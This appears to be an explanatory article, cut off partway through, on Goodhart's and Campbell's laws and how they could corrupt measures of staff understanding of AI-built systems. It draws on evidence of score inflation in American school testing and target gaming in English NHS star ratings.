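# Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and measures of how well people understand AI-built systems

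## What comprehension metrics are and why consequences can spoil them

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both hold that an indicator tends to become less trustworthy once people base rewards, penalties or policy on it. An economist studying British monetary policy and a psychologist studying American social programmes arrived at them separately in the 1970s, and researchers have since applied them to school tests, hospital targets and police statistics. The laws are now also relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). These companies delegate much of their own programming and research to AI systems, and they and their regulators may want evidence that human staff still understand what those systems produce. A comprehension metric is any recorded indicator of that understanding, such as a quiz score, a graded explanation or a reviewer's sign-off.

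### Why developers might test their own staff

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) starts from reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The paper points out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work.

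People nevertheless remain responsible for overseeing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes metrics for tracking automated AI research, defines oversight as understanding the development process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written output for errors. The paper describes several ways automation could reduce that understanding. Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of a codebase that they need to spot mistakes. The AI systems also produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review, and a faster pace leaves less time to review them.

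The same paper gives reasons for expecting the opposite. Automating routine work could leave researchers more time for oversight, and AI systems keep extensive logs that human colleagues do not. Chan and colleagues compare the change to the move from assembly language to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaved roughly as they intended. Finding out whether staff understand less than they used to therefore requires measurement.

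Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, an account of an expert workshop held in July 2025, that researchers already find it hard to fully understand the outputs of current AI systems. In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. He adds that companies cannot see this gap in their usual metrics, because delivery speed and test coverage can both look healthy while understanding declines.

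### What the indicators record

An organisation that wanted to close this gap in its figures could choose from six main kinds of indicator. Each records something real, but treating it as evidence of understanding requires a further inference.

| Indicator | What it records directly | What it only implies |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Answers to particular questions on a particular day | Knowledge of everything the questions left out |
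| Explanation, written or spoken | The account a person gave, and any replies to follow-up questions | That the reasoning is the person's own and would hold up in an unfamiliar failure |
| Planted faults | Whether a reviewer found errors that a colleague inserted on purpose | The ability to find errors that nobody knows about |
| Review approval | That someone approved a change | That the approver read the change and understood it |
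| Time spent reviewing | How long the work was open on a screen | Attention during that time |
| Training completion | That someone reached the end of a course | That the person learned the material and can use it |

Quizzes, explanations and planted faults require people to demonstrate their understanding. Approvals, review times and training records are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence of understanding because they only show that an activity took place. Osmani argues that organisations have long assumed that reviewed code is understood, and that this assumption no longer holds when engineers approve AI-written changes they have not fully understood. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that laboratories track review and documentation statistics. They would use a fall in these figures to decide where an auditor should look, but they warn that stable figures are not evidence of good comprehension.

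The conditions in which people take a test affect how well it measures comprehension, even if the test is demanding. Osmani describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a comprehension quiz, against 67% for those who worked without one. The researchers used the quiz to study learning. If an employer gave it every year and promoted the top scorers, engineers would have reasons to prepare for the quiz itself, and a score of 67% might no longer indicate the same level of understanding.

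### Two laws and a popular wording

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper, reprinted in 1984, dealt with Britain's troubled experience with a system of monetary control introduced in 1971. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists Goodhart's as the first reference to the law.

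*Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart (2025), explains how the law originated. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country chose the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had targeted. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The entry describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

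Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, stated his law in a 1970s essay on evaluating social programmes. As quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, it says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, people in Chicago trusted the census and suspected the vote, even though voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. His explanation was that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, dates Campbell's discovery before Goodhart's and treats the two as independent.

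The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". Her 1997 article, *'Improving ratings'*, was about the spread of auditing in British universities, and Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in their glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, that she was discussing examination performance. McIntyre (2000) traces her restatement to an earlier essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin.

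The three statements make different claims. Goodhart's law is about prediction. A pattern that held while nobody acted on it tends to stop holding once people do. For a quiz, this would mean that scores no longer predict which engineers can diagnose a failure. In Campbell's law, heavier use of a measure brings heavier corruption, and the activity is damaged as well as the number. Engineers who spend their study time on quiz topics could come to understand the whole system less well than before. Strathern's version is the easiest to remember and the least careful. It omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", so a reader could take it to mean that any target ruins any measure at once.

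### Four ways for a metric and its goal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms that cause the damage, which none of these statements explains. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal, *G*, but can observe only a metric, *M*, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold on *M*. For comprehension metrics, *G* is a person's understanding of a system and *M* is the recorded result.

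**Regressional.** Suppose that a quiz score equals understanding plus random error, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. An employer who picks the highest scorers then picks partly for luck. If understanding and error both follow bell curves, and the errors average zero, the expected understanding of a person who scores *M* is

E[*G* | *M*] = μ + (σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_e)) × (*M* − μ)

where μ is the average score, σ²_G is the variance of understanding and σ²_e is the variance of the error. With an average of 60 and standard deviations of 12 for understanding and 6 for error, the fraction is 144/180, or 0.8. Someone who scores 90 has an expected understanding of 84. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and suggests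 that it is the easiest of the four to beat, since standard probability theory gives the correction. Both points stand. An employer can mark down every high score by the right amount on average and still not know which of the high scorers was lucky.

In the **extremal** kind of failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail outside it. Among engineers who approve between five and fifteen changes a week, those who approve more may well know the codebase better, because they read more of it. An engineer who approves 200 a week cannot be reading them properly. A company that picked its best-informed staff from the top of the approvals list would find the people who read least, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. *Embedded Agency* points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because it involves a sharp change that the earlier data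 did not contain.

In the **causal** form, the people in charge break the link between the measure and the goal by intervening. For example, a company might notice that teams with thorough documentation understand their systems well, and then have an AI system write thorough documentation for every team. Engineers used to produce documentation as they worked out how things fitted together. Now that the AI system writes it, its quality no longer indicates how well the engineers understand their systems. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who coaches pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests had agreed partly because both reflected those skills, so they are likely to agree less once every pupil has them.

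In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, people whose interests differ from the regulator's may act on the metric themselves. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category. An engineer who wants a promotion, for example, could memorise last year's questions. A reward can also prompt behaviour that did not exist before. In an often-told story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a laboratory paid engineers for each fault they found when reviewing AI-written code, they might leave easy faults in it to find later.

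Only the adversarial mechanism requires anyone to work against the metric's purpose. *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a newsletter essay, goes further and argues that even honest pursuit of a metric will harm the goal if people take it far enough. One of its examples is test coverage, the share of code that tests run, which programmers can raise without testing the interactions where the worst bugs arise. The examples show that honest pursuit can do harm, but not that it always does or how soon the harm begins.

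### A worked example with 100 components

Suppose a software system has 100 equally important components, and an engineer either understands a component or does not. The company's quiz always has the same 20 questions, each about a different component.

At the start the engineer understands a tenth of the system, spread evenly, and so answers 2 of the 20 questions correctly. The company then announces that the score will count towards promotion. The engineer drills the 20 familiar components until all of them are clear and leaves the other 80 alone. The result is

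20 + (0.1 × 80) = 28 components understood.

The quiz score has risen by 90 percentage points to 100%, while understanding of the system has risen by 18. The remaining 72 points are score inflation, the part of a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in the knowledge the test represents.

| | Components understood | Score on the fixed quiz | Expected score on 20 random components |
|---|---|---|---|
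| Engineer before drilling | 10 of 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Engineer after drilling | 28 of 100 | 100% | 28% |
| Colleague with even knowledge | 60 of 100 | 60% | 60% |

The colleague in the last row, who did no drilling, understands more than twice as much of the system as the engineer but ranks far lower on the fixed quiz. A company that used this score to decide promotions would choose the wrong person.

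Drawing the 20 components at random from all 100 corrects the ranking. The engineer who drilled would then average 5.6 correct answers, and about 19 draws in 20 would give between 3 and 9. On a quiz of only five random questions, this engineer would have about a 1 in 770 chance of answering all of them correctly. Random selection also removes the advantage of studying particular components, because learning any 18 more adds 18 percentage points to the expected score.

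Bodkin and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to choosing which pieces of work to audit. If staff fail to understand a quarter of a laboratory's projects, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If they fail to understand one project in twenty, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random checks are therefore a good way to expose widespread ignorance, but it takes many more of them to find rare gaps.

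Someone could also understand each of the 100 components on its own without understanding how they work together, and no quiz on single components would reveal that gap. Osmani retells a case, first described by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, of a student team that by its seventh week could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

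### From honest adaptation to fraud

The engineer in the example broke no rules and did learn something. People's responses to a measured target range from useful to criminal, and the different kinds need separate names because their remedies differ.

Designers of a metric hope for honest adaptation. For example, an engineer who hears that there will be a quiz on the whole system studies the whole system, and both their score and their understanding improve. Narrowing means concentrating on what the metric covers and neglecting the rest, as in the example of the 20 components. It is usually legal, and the person doing it may see it as ordinary preparation.

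In manipulation, people go further and arrange the circumstances so that an accurate record gives a false impression. A manager might schedule the quiz for a week when the weakest members of the team are away, or a reviewer might leave a file open over lunch to lengthen the recorded reviewing time. Fraud is making the record itself false, for example by sitting a quiz in someone else's name, passing off an AI system's answers as one's own, altering a score, or signing for a check that never took place. That last case can be hard to tell from habit, since many people sign after a glance and think little of it. "Ritual sign-off" means a signature or ticked box for a check that nobody did or that somebody did without attention.

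Gaming covers narrowing, manipulation and fraud, all of which improve the measured result without improving what it is supposed to show. Whether an action counts as gaming, and which form it takes, depends partly on the rules. For example, asking an AI assistant for help is fraud in a closed-book examination but normal practice in an open-book one. A remedy for one form may do nothing about another. Random questions would have exposed the engineer who drilled 20 components, but a person who secretly passed every question to a capable AI system could score 100% whichever questions were drawn.

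### What could depend on the result

How far people go along this scale depends partly on the stakes, meaning the rewards or penalties that follow from a measured result. An engineer's promotion, pay or permission to approve changes alone could depend on the result, as could a team's permission to deploy a system or a company's approval from a regulator. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act leaves unclear how much these people must understand, and a company might well offer quiz results or training records as evidence that they understand enough.

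Under Bodkin and colleagues' own proposal, independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, and a failure would pause the release of every system that depends on it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything. To reduce the temptation to cheat, the proposal would not let the results affect individual performance reviews. A team with a launch date would still have a strong reason to want a pass, and Bodkin and colleagues expect some people to cram for the meeting or rely on AI tools for their answers.

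According to Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, authorities that set targets often want to show that they have met them, and so may overlook manipulation by those they regulate. A laboratory that has told a regulator that its engineers understand its systems would have the same reason to overlook manipulation of its own quiz.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a mathematical paper, shows that the size of the damage can vary widely even in a very simple model, where the metric equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large errors are common enough (the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than that of the goal), then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with lower attainment of the goal. The result does not carry over exactly to quiz scores, which stop at 100%, but the contrast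 between small and very large errors is still useful. Guesses and off days add small errors to everyone's score, while a leaked answer key adds an enormous error to a few people's scores and puts them at the top.

The laws describe a tendency, so an organisation has to find out how strong it is in each case. The high-stakes score isn't enough to judge this, because it looks the same whether people's knowledge is broad or narrow. The organisation also needs an audit measure, which is a second measurement of the same understanding, either with little depending on the result or with questions that nobody could have prepared for.

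## School tests that reuse predictable questions

Since about 1990, researchers in the United States have compared scores on high-stakes school tests with scores on other tests of the same subject, and have often found that scores rise faster on the high-stakes tests. This score inflation can happen without cheating, because teachers who can predict which questions will be on a test can prepare pupils for those questions and neglect the rest of the subject. The critic Richard Phelps rejects this explanation and blames lax test security instead.

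### How a test stands in for a subject

A mathematics test with 40 questions covers a small part of what pupils should know, but parents and officials treat the score as a measure of how well pupils know mathematics as a whole. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) explains when that interpretation is justified. It divides both the test and the subject into "performance elements", a deliberately vague term for anything that affects a pupil's score or matters to the people who interpret it. Each element has two weights. Its test weight is how much the score changes when a pupil gets better at that element (formally, the partial derivative of the score with respect to performance on it). Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the conclusion people draw from the score. Inference weights are usually vague and hard for test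 designers to quantify.

This invented example shows what can happen when a test's weights differ from the importance of each topic. Suppose that fractions, geometry and statistics matter equally, but the test gives half its marks each to fractions and geometry and none to statistics. A teacher moves lessons from statistics to the other two topics. Pupils then improve by 12 points each in fractions and geometry but lose 12 points in statistics.

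Change in test score = (½ × 12) + (½ × 12) + (0 × −12) = 12 points

Change in knowledge = (⅓ × 12) + (⅓ × 12) + (⅓ × −12) = 4 points

The other 8 points are score inflation, although the pupils really have become better at fractions and geometry.

A test that covers only some topics does less harm when little depends on the result. Pupils who are good at fractions tend to be good at statistics too, so one is a fair guide to the other. High stakes can weaken that connection, because teachers and pupils then practise the tested topics without the rest, like the engineer who practised on only 20 of 100 components.

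They can only do this if they know roughly what will be on the test, and they often do. According to Koretz and Béguin, some test writers lack the time, money or imagination to vary their questions, while others repeat them on purpose because similar questions make it easier to compare results from year to year. The Educational Testing Service, a large American test developer, has built templates that generate near-copies of a question. Jennings and Bearak, who analysed tests from three states in 2014, found that a small number of standards (official statements of what pupils should learn) typically supplied a large share of the points. Pupils also did better on the standards that had come up most in earlier years. The US Navy has also had trouble with repeated exam questions.

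### From shifting lessons to changing answers

Koretz and Béguin use "reallocation" to mean moving lessons and other resources towards what a test covers, either between subjects or within one. Brian Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago found that mathematics and reading scores rose sharply after the school system attached consequences to its test. Younger pupils made no such gain on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers had shifted effort towards the tested content, and schools had also influenced which pupils' results counted.

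Schools can also shift attention between pupils. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on "bubble students", whose expected scores fall just short of the pass line. Where a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, these pupils make more progress than others on the high-stakes test, but not on low-stakes ones. A company that counted how many engineers passed a comprehension quiz would create the same threshold effect, giving managers a reason to coach engineers who nearly pass and leave the weakest alone.

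Coaching, in Koretz and Béguin's sense, is narrower than reallocation and means teaching details of the test that don't matter to anyone's conclusion about the pupil. For example, a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam told pupils that questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers, so they could use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorises these ratios can get the marks without learning the theorem. Coaching can also target the marking scheme. One teacher told researchers, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

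After reallocation, a good result in fractions can still be accurate, but it is not reliable evidence that a student is good at mathematics in general. Coaching makes even the fractions result wrong. For example, an engineer who noticed that the longest answer in a quiz was usually correct could score higher without understanding any component better.

Some teachers go further and change the answers. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) cites Jacob and Levitt's estimate that teachers or other staff manipulated scores in about 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms. The practice became noticeably more common after fairly small changes in incentives. But an incentive scheme for teachers in Israel had no such effect. In southern Italy, researchers traced some manipulation to teachers who took shortcuts when copying answer sheets.

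### A district that went back to its old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils, aged about eight or nine, in an unnamed large, poor urban district. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to Test B, a similar commercial test, and kept publishing each school's results. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 of the district's schools.

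The scores were grade equivalents, which express a result as a year and month of schooling. A score of 3.7 was the national midpoint for third-graders in spring.

| Median school | Test C, 1986 (in use) | Test B, 1987 (new) | Test B, 1990 (in use) | Test C, 1990 (given again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, partly because Test B's national norms were more recent and more demanding. Scores on Test B had recovered by 1990, but the same schools' scores on Test C were about four months lower than in 1986. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted Test C to newer norms, the median school scored about six months higher in mathematics on Test B than on Test C, and one school scored more than three years higher.

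In reading, by contrast, scores on Test B barely recovered after the initial drop, and in 1990 the median school did no better on it than on Test C. Even so, scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since the district stopped using it.

Pupils might have made less effort on a test that did not count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style, a few weeks after the official sitting. The median results differed by no more than one month of schooling or two percentile points. Low motivation therefore seems a poor explanation for the much larger gaps, although practice from the official sitting could have hidden some of its effect. The sample also scored higher than the district as a whole.

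The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but used other formats, such as open-ended questions. Because these formats are harder for everyone, the researchers based the scoring on pupils in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with a different high-stakes test. Pupils in the district under study scored 7 months lower in mathematics and 3 months lower in reading on the new test than on Test B.

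Roughly 750 pupils took both tests in the same year, and their median mathematics result was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. A real decline in mathematics between 1986 and 1990 could explain the fall on Test C, but not this difference. The study covers one grade in one district, and Koretz and colleagues called their findings preliminary. Still, the findings suggest that when a company replaces a familiar quiz, scores will probably drop and then climb again, and the climb may only mean that staff have got used to the new questions.

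### Comparing state tests with a national one

Most later studies used an existing audit test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress. This federal test is given to samples of pupils and has no stakes for them or their schools. It covers a broad range of content, and teachers rarely prepare pupils for it.

In Kentucky, scores on the state's high-stakes fourth-grade reading test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while scores on the national assessment did not rise. A 1998 study by Koretz and Barron also found much larger gains on the Kentucky test than on the national one. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues cite it among several studies as evidence that gains on state tests were two to six times as large as those on the national assessment.

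Texas became a political test case because its state scores had risen extraordinarily fast and its governor was running for president. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared those scores with the state's results on the national assessment. They found that Texas fourth-graders had improved significantly more in mathematics than pupils nationally, but by less than the state test implied. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts this with an earlier study from the same research organisation, RAND, which had praised the state's national assessment results. The two findings can be reconciled, since Texas pupils could have made real progress that the state test exaggerated.

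As a different check, Haney compared results on the state's exit exam with results on a college-readiness test in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of pupils passing all parts of the exit exam rose by 20%, while the share passing all parts of the college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This comparison is weaker because a change in who took the college test could also have lowered its pass rate.

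Even a good audit test has limits. Koretz and Béguin point out that the national assessment covers only three grades and is not given every year. It may also cover different content from the state test and exclude different pupils, and pupils may try less hard on it. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, warn that real learning may not show up equally on two tests with different purposes. They conclude that a simple comparison of trends is useful only when the gap between them is very large.

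The state test also has to stay the same long enough to show whether pupils are improving, although frequent changes make it harder to coach for. In New York, average eighth-grade math scores on the national assessment fell from 280 in 2019 to 271 in 2024, and the share of pupils rated proficient fell from 34% to 26%. Manhattan Institute's *New York State Math Standards Keep Changing While Students Stagnate* notes that over the past decade the state has changed its own test's design, scoring scale and proficiency standards, which limits the test's value as a check on the national results.

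### Audit questions inside the live test

Koretz and Béguin proposed putting the audit into the high-stakes test itself, which they call a self-monitoring assessment. Most of the questions stay the same, but the designers add audit questions on the same subject that do not follow the usual patterns. Some cover important content that the test normally omits, and others present familiar content in an unfamiliar way. If every routine question on Pythagoras's theorem has a whole-number answer, an audit question might have a decimal answer and allow a calculator. Pupils answer both kinds in the same sitting, so they have the same reason to try hard on each.

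A lower score on the audit questions may only mean that those questions are harder. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues therefore looked at whether the drop was larger among pupils whose teachers had more reason to prepare them for the test.

| | Routine questions correct | Audit questions correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who just missed the pass line last year | 72% | 50% | 22 points |
| Other pupils | 76% | 60% | 16 points |

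The gaps differ by 22 − 16 = 6 points. If the audit questions are harder by the same amount for both groups, the extra difficulty cancels out, and the 6 points are a sign of test preparation. That assumption could fail if, for instance, unfamiliar questions are especially hard for weaker pupils.

New York State let the researchers try the method on its mathematics tests in three grades. To write the audit questions, they sorted several years of past questions by standard and looked for recurring omissions and formats. In one trial, they added six audit questions to a separate field test that did not count. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard. A later trial used the live test and reached far more pupils, but each pupil saw only four audit questions. When the state lengthened its tests and included standards it had never tested before, the researchers ran a third trial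 that used the questions on those standards as the audit.

In many of the comparisons, the gap was larger where earlier research would predict more test preparation, such as among pupils who had just missed the proficiency line or in poorer schools. Several others found no such difference. The researchers had expected their designs to understate any effect, and concluded that they needed to learn more about what makes a good audit question. New York's scores were already known to be inflated, so these results show that audit questions can miss real inflation. A company that put a handful of unfamiliar questions into a quiz for 50 engineers would have far less data than New York, so finding no gap would tell it little.

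### Marks raised at the pass line

Audit questions measure what pupils know, so they would not have caught the most thoroughly documented manipulation in New York, which happened after pupils had handed in their papers. The Regents Examinations are the state's high-school exams, scored from 0 to 100, and pupils have to pass five core subjects to graduate. For most of the 2000s, the passing score was 55 for a basic diploma and 65 for the more prestigious Regents Diploma. Teachers at each pupil's own school marked the papers, including the essays. In mathematics and science, the rules required them to mark a paper again if it scored between 60 and 64.

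Dee and colleagues examined 1.6 million core exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. Without interference, the number of exams at each score should follow a fairly smooth curve. The researchers estimated that curve from scores away from the pass lines and counted how many exams were missing just below each line and how many extra ones appeared at or just above it.

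Share of exams manipulated = ½ × (missing share below the line + extra share at or above it)

The result was about 6% of all core exams. Among papers that would otherwise have fallen just short, it was 44%.

In mathematics and science, almost all the extra papers landed exactly on 55 or 65. Teachers correcting honest marking errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because they would lower some marks as well as raise others, and the raised marks would not stop at the pass line.

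Dee, Jacob and McCrary (2011) estimated in *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* that 3% to 5% of the scores that qualified for a diploma statewide should have been fails. They also describe warnings that the state's education department had received years earlier. When its experts re-marked a random selection of papers from June 2005, 80% got a lower score than the school had given. The manipulation continued until the *Wall Street Journal* obtained statewide data through a freedom-of-information request and published an analysis in February 2011. This case fits Goodhart's observation that authorities may overlook manipulation of their own targets.

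In May 2011 the state banned schools from re-marking papers that had just failed. In June 2012 some New York City schools sent their papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools marked them, and by June 2013 all the city's high schools did so. Dee and colleagues measured how many papers just short of the pass mark of 65 were still moved up to a pass after each change.

| June exams | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
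|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, with central marking in the first group only | 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero | 12% |
| 2013, with central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The ban removed most of the manipulation, and central marking removed the rest. Nobody knows whether central marking alone would have been enough, because no school used it without the ban.

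Dee and colleagues found few signs that teachers were acting under pressure. Manipulation was already common in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city systems began to rate schools on these exams. During an experiment that tied school bonuses partly to Regents results, teachers in participating schools manipulated 41% of near-miss papers, compared with 44% in the others. The researchers think many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Engineers who marked their colleagues' explanations of an AI-built system would face a similar temptation, even if their pay did not depend on the result.

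The extra marks helped some pupils and hurt others. Pupils whose scores teachers had raised to the pass mark were about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to attempt the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that pupils close to dropping out benefited from the pass, while stronger pupils missed the chance to master the basics. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam and eventually passed, some scoring well above the pass mark. A false pass on a comprehension quiz could do the same harm, because neither the engineer nor the employer would see a reason for further study.

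### Is lax security the real cause?

The dispute over what causes score inflation goes back to the 1980s, when John Cannell reported that almost every American state claimed test scores above the national average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Koretz and his colleagues came to see teaching to the test as a major cause. Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the cause is lax test security, whatever the stakes. In his view, the case against high stakes rests on an outdated definition of the term and on a few studies that left out an important variable. He also objects that outsiders can't identify the district or the tests in the 1991 study. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* criticizes research by Koretz and his collaborators for not controlling for how schools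 administered the tests. The same site says Cannell mainly blamed cheating and lax security.

Phelps has a point about the comparisons with the national assessment. If state scores rise four times as fast as national ones, the ratio alone cannot show how much of the difference came from coaching and how much from leaked questions or altered answers. The Regents exams also partly support him, because manipulation there did not increase with pressure on schools, and tighter control over marking ended it.

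The stakes still mattered in New York, where teachers changed marks around the scores that decided whether a pupil got a diploma. Manipulation around 55 declined as that score became less important for graduation. In Chicago, cheating increased when the incentives to cheat increased. Lax security gave teachers the opportunity in both cities, but it doesn't explain which scores they changed.

Cheating is also a poor explanation for the 1991 results. If teachers had leaked the official questions or corrected pupils' answers, their pupils should have done worse on the parallel form, which had different questions and was given by the researchers. They did about equally well, so their advantage carried over to new questions in Test B's style, as it would if teachers had prepared them for that kind of test. This is strong evidence against widespread cheating in those classrooms, but the sample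 was too small to prove the same for the whole district.

New York State marked its tests for younger pupils centrally, so teachers could not raise marks as they had on the Regents exams. Dee and colleagues found no suspicious jump at the pass lines in New York City's results on these tests, but scores still became inflated. According to Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, average scores on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as New York's scores on the national assessment did in four. Central marking could not rule out leaked questions. The state's education commissioner and the head of its Board of Regents publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

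## Waiting-time and ambulance targets in the English health service

Between 2001 and 2005 the British government gave every hospital and ambulance service in England's National Health Service (NHS) a public rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of the lowest-rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Reported waits fell quickly. Inspectors and auditors found that some organisations had altered their records or moved delays to places where nobody counted them. But many of the improvements were real, and later research suggests that the target for emergency departments saved lives.

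### Star ratings and managers' jobs

NHS hospitals and ambulance services belong to organisations called trusts. The star ratings combined about 50 targets and indicators into one grade, in which a few "key targets" counted most. The government first rated acute hospitals in 2001 and added ambulance trusts in 2002.

Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe the consequences of a bad rating. In the first year, the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In October 2004 the *Sun*, which sold over three million copies, named the chief executives of nine zero-rated hospitals under the heading "You make us sick!" Nurses at one such hospital asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform. Three-star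 trusts received public praise and more freedom from central control.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also set targets, but they did not publish rankings, and managers there faced much milder consequences for missing a target.

### What governing by targets assumes

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call the English system "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning, which also combined targets with punishment. They argue that any such system rests on two assumptions.

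One assumption behind the targets is that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole. Some indicators are "dials", which give a reliable reading, while others are "tin openers", which only show where someone should investigate. Waiting time looks like a dial. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, because hospitals that take sicker patients have more deaths. The NHS had no usable data for much of what matters in medicine, so the government had to assume that this unmeasured work would not suffer. Hospitals' star ratings were a poor guide to its quality. Bevan and Hood cite a study of adult critical care that found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the clinical quality of that care.

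The other assumption is that gaming will stay at a tolerable level. Bevan and Hood sort the people who work under targets into four types. "Saints" report their own failures, as a London hospital did in 2000 when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. "Honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's aims but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those aims and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing, as did Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. Targets can work if most people are saints or honest triers and remain so, but honest staff may change their behaviour once they see gamers rewarded.

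When a trust reports that it has met its target, the government cannot tell whether the trust performed well, neglected work that nobody measures, met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or falsified the figures. An employer has the same problem when all its engineers pass a comprehension quiz.

### Ratchet effects, threshold effects and output distortion

Bevan and Hood take three kinds of gaming from research on the Soviet economy. One is the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back because this year's result sets next year's target. A wise Soviet factory director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Goddard and colleagues found clear ratchet effects in the NHS cost targets of the 1990s. The same could happen if a company required each engineer to beat last year's quiz score by five points, because someone able to score 90 in the first year would have a reason to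 score 70 instead.

In a threshold effect, results cluster around the target. Poor performers improve until they reach it, and good performers have no reason to stay far above it. English ambulance trusts aimed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls in time, and few did much better. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more people quickly. If a quiz has a pass mark of 80%, an engineer who knows a system thoroughly might likewise let that knowledge lapse until it is just enough to pass.

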